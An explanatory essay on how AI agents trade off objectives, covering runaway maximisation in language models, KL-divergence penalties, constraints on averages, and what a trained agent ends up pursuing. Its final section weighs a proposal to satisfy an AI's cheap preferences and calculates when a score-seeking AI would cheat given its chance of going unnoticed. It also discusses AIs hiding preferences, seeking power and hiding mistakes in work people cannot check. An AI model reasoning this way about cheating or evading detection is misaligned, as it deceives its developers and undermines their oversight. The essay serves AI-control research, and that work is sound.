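*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could balance objectives over long periods. The models received short text descriptions with only the essential measurements, so they didn't have to navigate a simulated world. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, asks whether the runaway maximisation discussed in reinforcement learning also occurs in language models.

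*Black box interpretability methodology blueprint* reports that the models occasionally switched to maximising a single objective without limit. This happened both when they were supposed to keep several quantities near their targets and when they were supposed to balance objectives with no upper limit. The blueprint proposes follow-up research into why this happens, along with a common measure of over-optimisation and ways to reduce it.

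The models may fail in these ways because they lose track of their instructions or repeat a pattern from their earlier actions, so the failures don't show that they value the objectives as perfect substitutes. The camper who forgets about water and keeps collecting bread isn't treating bread as a replacement for water. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing how much each action contributes to each objective. A model that treated the objectives as perfect substitutes should switch to whichever action now contributed more overall, while one repeating a pattern would carry on as before.

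### Mixing caused by a training penalty

Language models can also mix their choices because of how developers train them. Developers often start with an existing model, called the reference policy, and subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from it. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

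Suppose the model has two possible answers with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. If the trained model gives the first answer with probability π, its objective is

π*r*₁ + (1 − π)*r*₂ − β[π ln 2π + (1 − π) ln 2(1 − π)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best odds of the first answer against the second:

π/(1 − π) = e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β).

With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better answer are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so the model gives it 73 per cent of the time. This mixture scores 0.962 after the penalty, whereas always giving the better answer would score 0.931 because it would move the model further from the reference policy. At β = 0.02 the model would give the better answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and at β = 1, 52 per cent.

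The reference policy also affects how often the trained model gives each answer. If the reference policy gives the better answer only 10 per cent of the time, the trained model's odds of giving it fall to a ninth of their previous value. At β = 0.1, the trained model then gives the better answer 23 per cent of the time, so a model's most frequent answer may not be the one with the higher reward.

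None of this depends on a taste for variety, because the two answers could earn the same kind of reward. Doubling both rewards would help to identify the cause, because it would raise the model's share of better answers from 73 to 88 per cent, whereas doubling the value of every bundle wouldn't change a CES agent's proportions. Another test is whether the model's last answer affects its next one. An agent that wants some of each should favour the kind it has recently had less of, while a model that mixes only because of the penalty should use the same probabilities each time.

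### Steering with a penalty

A designer can also penalise an agent for producing unwanted outcomes. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence between the outcomes of an action and the outcomes the designer prefers. This penalty depends on outcomes, so it doesn't keep the agent close to a reference policy or encourage it to mix actions.

In their example, the designer prefers one kind of outcome three-quarters of the time and another kind one-quarter of the time. The first action produces exactly these proportions and earns no reward, so its total is 0. The second earns a reward of 1 but always produces the second kind of outcome. Its divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its total is

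1 − 1.39β.

The agent takes the second action every time if β is below about 0.72, and never takes it if β is higher. At β = 0.5 the action is worth 0.31, so the penalty has no effect on the agent's choice. If the reward were 2 instead of 1, β would have to exceed 1.44 to deter the agent. A penalty that deters the agent during testing may therefore fail completely when the agent meets a more rewarding opportunity.

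When two actions earn the same reward, any positive penalty on divergence decides between them. Wu and colleagues give an example in which both actions earn 1 but have divergences of 0.29 and 1.39. The agent takes the first action even if the penalty weight β is tiny, and gives up no reward by doing so.

The comparison is more complicated when actions have later effects. In another of their examples, one action brings no penalty at first but a penalty of 1 at every later step, while the other brings a penalty of 1 immediately and none afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 9 for the first action and 1 for the second. An agent that considered only the immediate penalty would choose the first, much like someone with one of Baum's bad habits.

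If the agent can choose how much of an activity to do, the shape of the penalty matters too. Suppose it can do up to 10 units of a harmful activity, each worth 1. A penalty of 1.1 per unit stops the activity completely, but if the reward rises to 2 per unit, the agent does all 10. With a penalty of 0.25*x*² for *x* units, the agent does 2 units at first and 4 after the reward doubles. The squared penalty never stops the activity, but the amount increases gradually with the reward instead of jumping from 0 to 10.

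### Constraints that reward can't outweigh

Instead of penalising an outcome, a designer can set a limit that forbids it. If the limit applies to every outcome, no reward makes up for breaking it. But designers often place the limit on an average, which can have strange results. Bowling and colleagues use an autonomous taxi to illustrate conflicts between objectives. Suppose such a taxi has three policies and its average safety score must be at least 0.

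| Policy | Average reward | Average safety score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −1 | No |
| Drive carefully | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Toss a coin each day between driving fast and staying parked | 5 | 0 | Yes |

The coin toss earns the most of the four while meeting the constraint, but it does so by keeping the taxi parked half the time so that it can drive dangerously the other half.

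No penalty could reliably reproduce this choice. If the designer instead adds the safety score, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the reward, driving fast is worth 10 − *w*, driving carefully 4 and staying parked *w*. The taxi always drives fast if *w* is below 5 and always stays parked if it is above 5. At exactly 5, driving fast and staying parked tie, so the coin toss is only one of many equally good policies. Careful driving is never best. Bowling and colleagues cite a result by Szepesvári that objectives with constraints generally can't be reduced to a single reward in this way.

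The taxi's preferences also violate independence. It prefers careful driving to fast driving, because fast driving on its own isn't allowed. But if each comes with an equal chance of staying parked, it prefers the gamble with fast driving, which is worth 5 rather than 2. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can also make preferences violate continuity, because every gamble between an allowed policy and a forbidden one may be forbidden.

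Applying the limit to each trip would rule out driving fast on any day. A per-trip limit is safer than a penalty if the designer can measure safety accurately and the agent always has an acceptable option. If every action carries some risk, the agent has the same difficulty as an agent with many objectives and may never drive at all.

### What a trained agent is pursuing

Penalties and constraints applied during training guide an agent's later behaviour only if what it has learned to do still conforms to them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from those of a designer who supplies the reward. The reward formula describes the designer's goals, often imperfectly. Training uses this formula to change the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not end up pursuing reward.

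A language model rewarded for short, correct answers might learn to value brevity, the approval of users or a high score, or it might just acquire a habit of writing short answers. Any of these could lead to the same behaviour during training. If the developers then started rewarding long answers and told the model, a model that wanted a high score would write longer answers, while one with a habit of brevity would keep writing short ones, at least until further training changed the habit.

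Observing behaviour in familiar situations isn't enough to tell these apart. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a designer can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action in the policy and −1 for any other. They also warn that inferring an agent's reward from its choices may give poor results if its preferences don't fit a sum of rewards. As with rats and pigeons, it is more informative to change the exchange rate between outcomes and see whether the agent responds as predicted.

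### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

An AI may acquire preferences that its developers didn't intend, and some of these may take few resources to satisfy. One proposal is to give the AI most of what it wants in those cases, as long as nobody catches it undermining the developers' control. For example, an AI that wants a high score could receive nearly the maximum for any honest attempt, plus a small bonus for good work.

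Suppose an AI cares only about a score between 0 and 1 and expects 0.4 for an honest attempt at a hard task. Cheating would score 1, or 0 if the developers notice. The AI should cheat if its chance of going unnoticed is above 40 per cent. If the developers guarantee 0.95 for an honest attempt, it should cheat only if that chance is above 95 per cent.

The developers' offer has to be a good substitute for what the AI could get by cheating. A score that the developers calculate and then ignore might satisfy an AI that wants only the score, but it wouldn't satisfy one that wants the score to influence how they train the next version of the model.

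The AI also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the developers will keep their word, and expects nothing otherwise, the guarantee is worth 0.76, and the AI does better by cheating whenever its chance of success is higher than that. Developers can build trust by keeping such promises consistently, including during experiments. But an AI may still hide its preferences because it expects the developers to disapprove of them or to give it less responsibility.

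Supporters of the proposal accept that it wouldn't control an AI that was almost certain of getting its way by force. It could also backfire if the AI has a more ambitious goal, such as gaining power, because that goal may have more influence over what the AI does once it has the score it wants. The AI would still have a guaranteed score to lose if the developers caught it pursuing that goal, so the overall effect depends on how much it cares about the score and the goal. Developers would need good evidence about the AI's other preferences before relying on this approach.

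A satisfied AI might also work less hard. Like the monkey that could get easy food after its session, an AI with a nearly guaranteed score might give up sooner on a difficult problem. People who have considered the proposal disagree about how serious this would be. A larger bonus would encourage more effort, but it would also increase the gain from cheating. Further training might restore the effort, but it might also teach the AI to want more than the developers had offered.

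Some critics argue that developers should give an AI the right preferences from the start, and stop building more powerful systems if they can't. Supporters agree that this would be better, but doubt that people concerned about safety will always be able to make that decision. They think the proposal would be most useful for safety research and other work that people can't easily check. An AI that wants a high score may hide mistakes in such work, while a satisfied AI that also wants to help has less reason to. Developers can measure how much less effort the AI puts into tasks they can check, but will find it harder to tell whether it has become more honest on tasks they can't.
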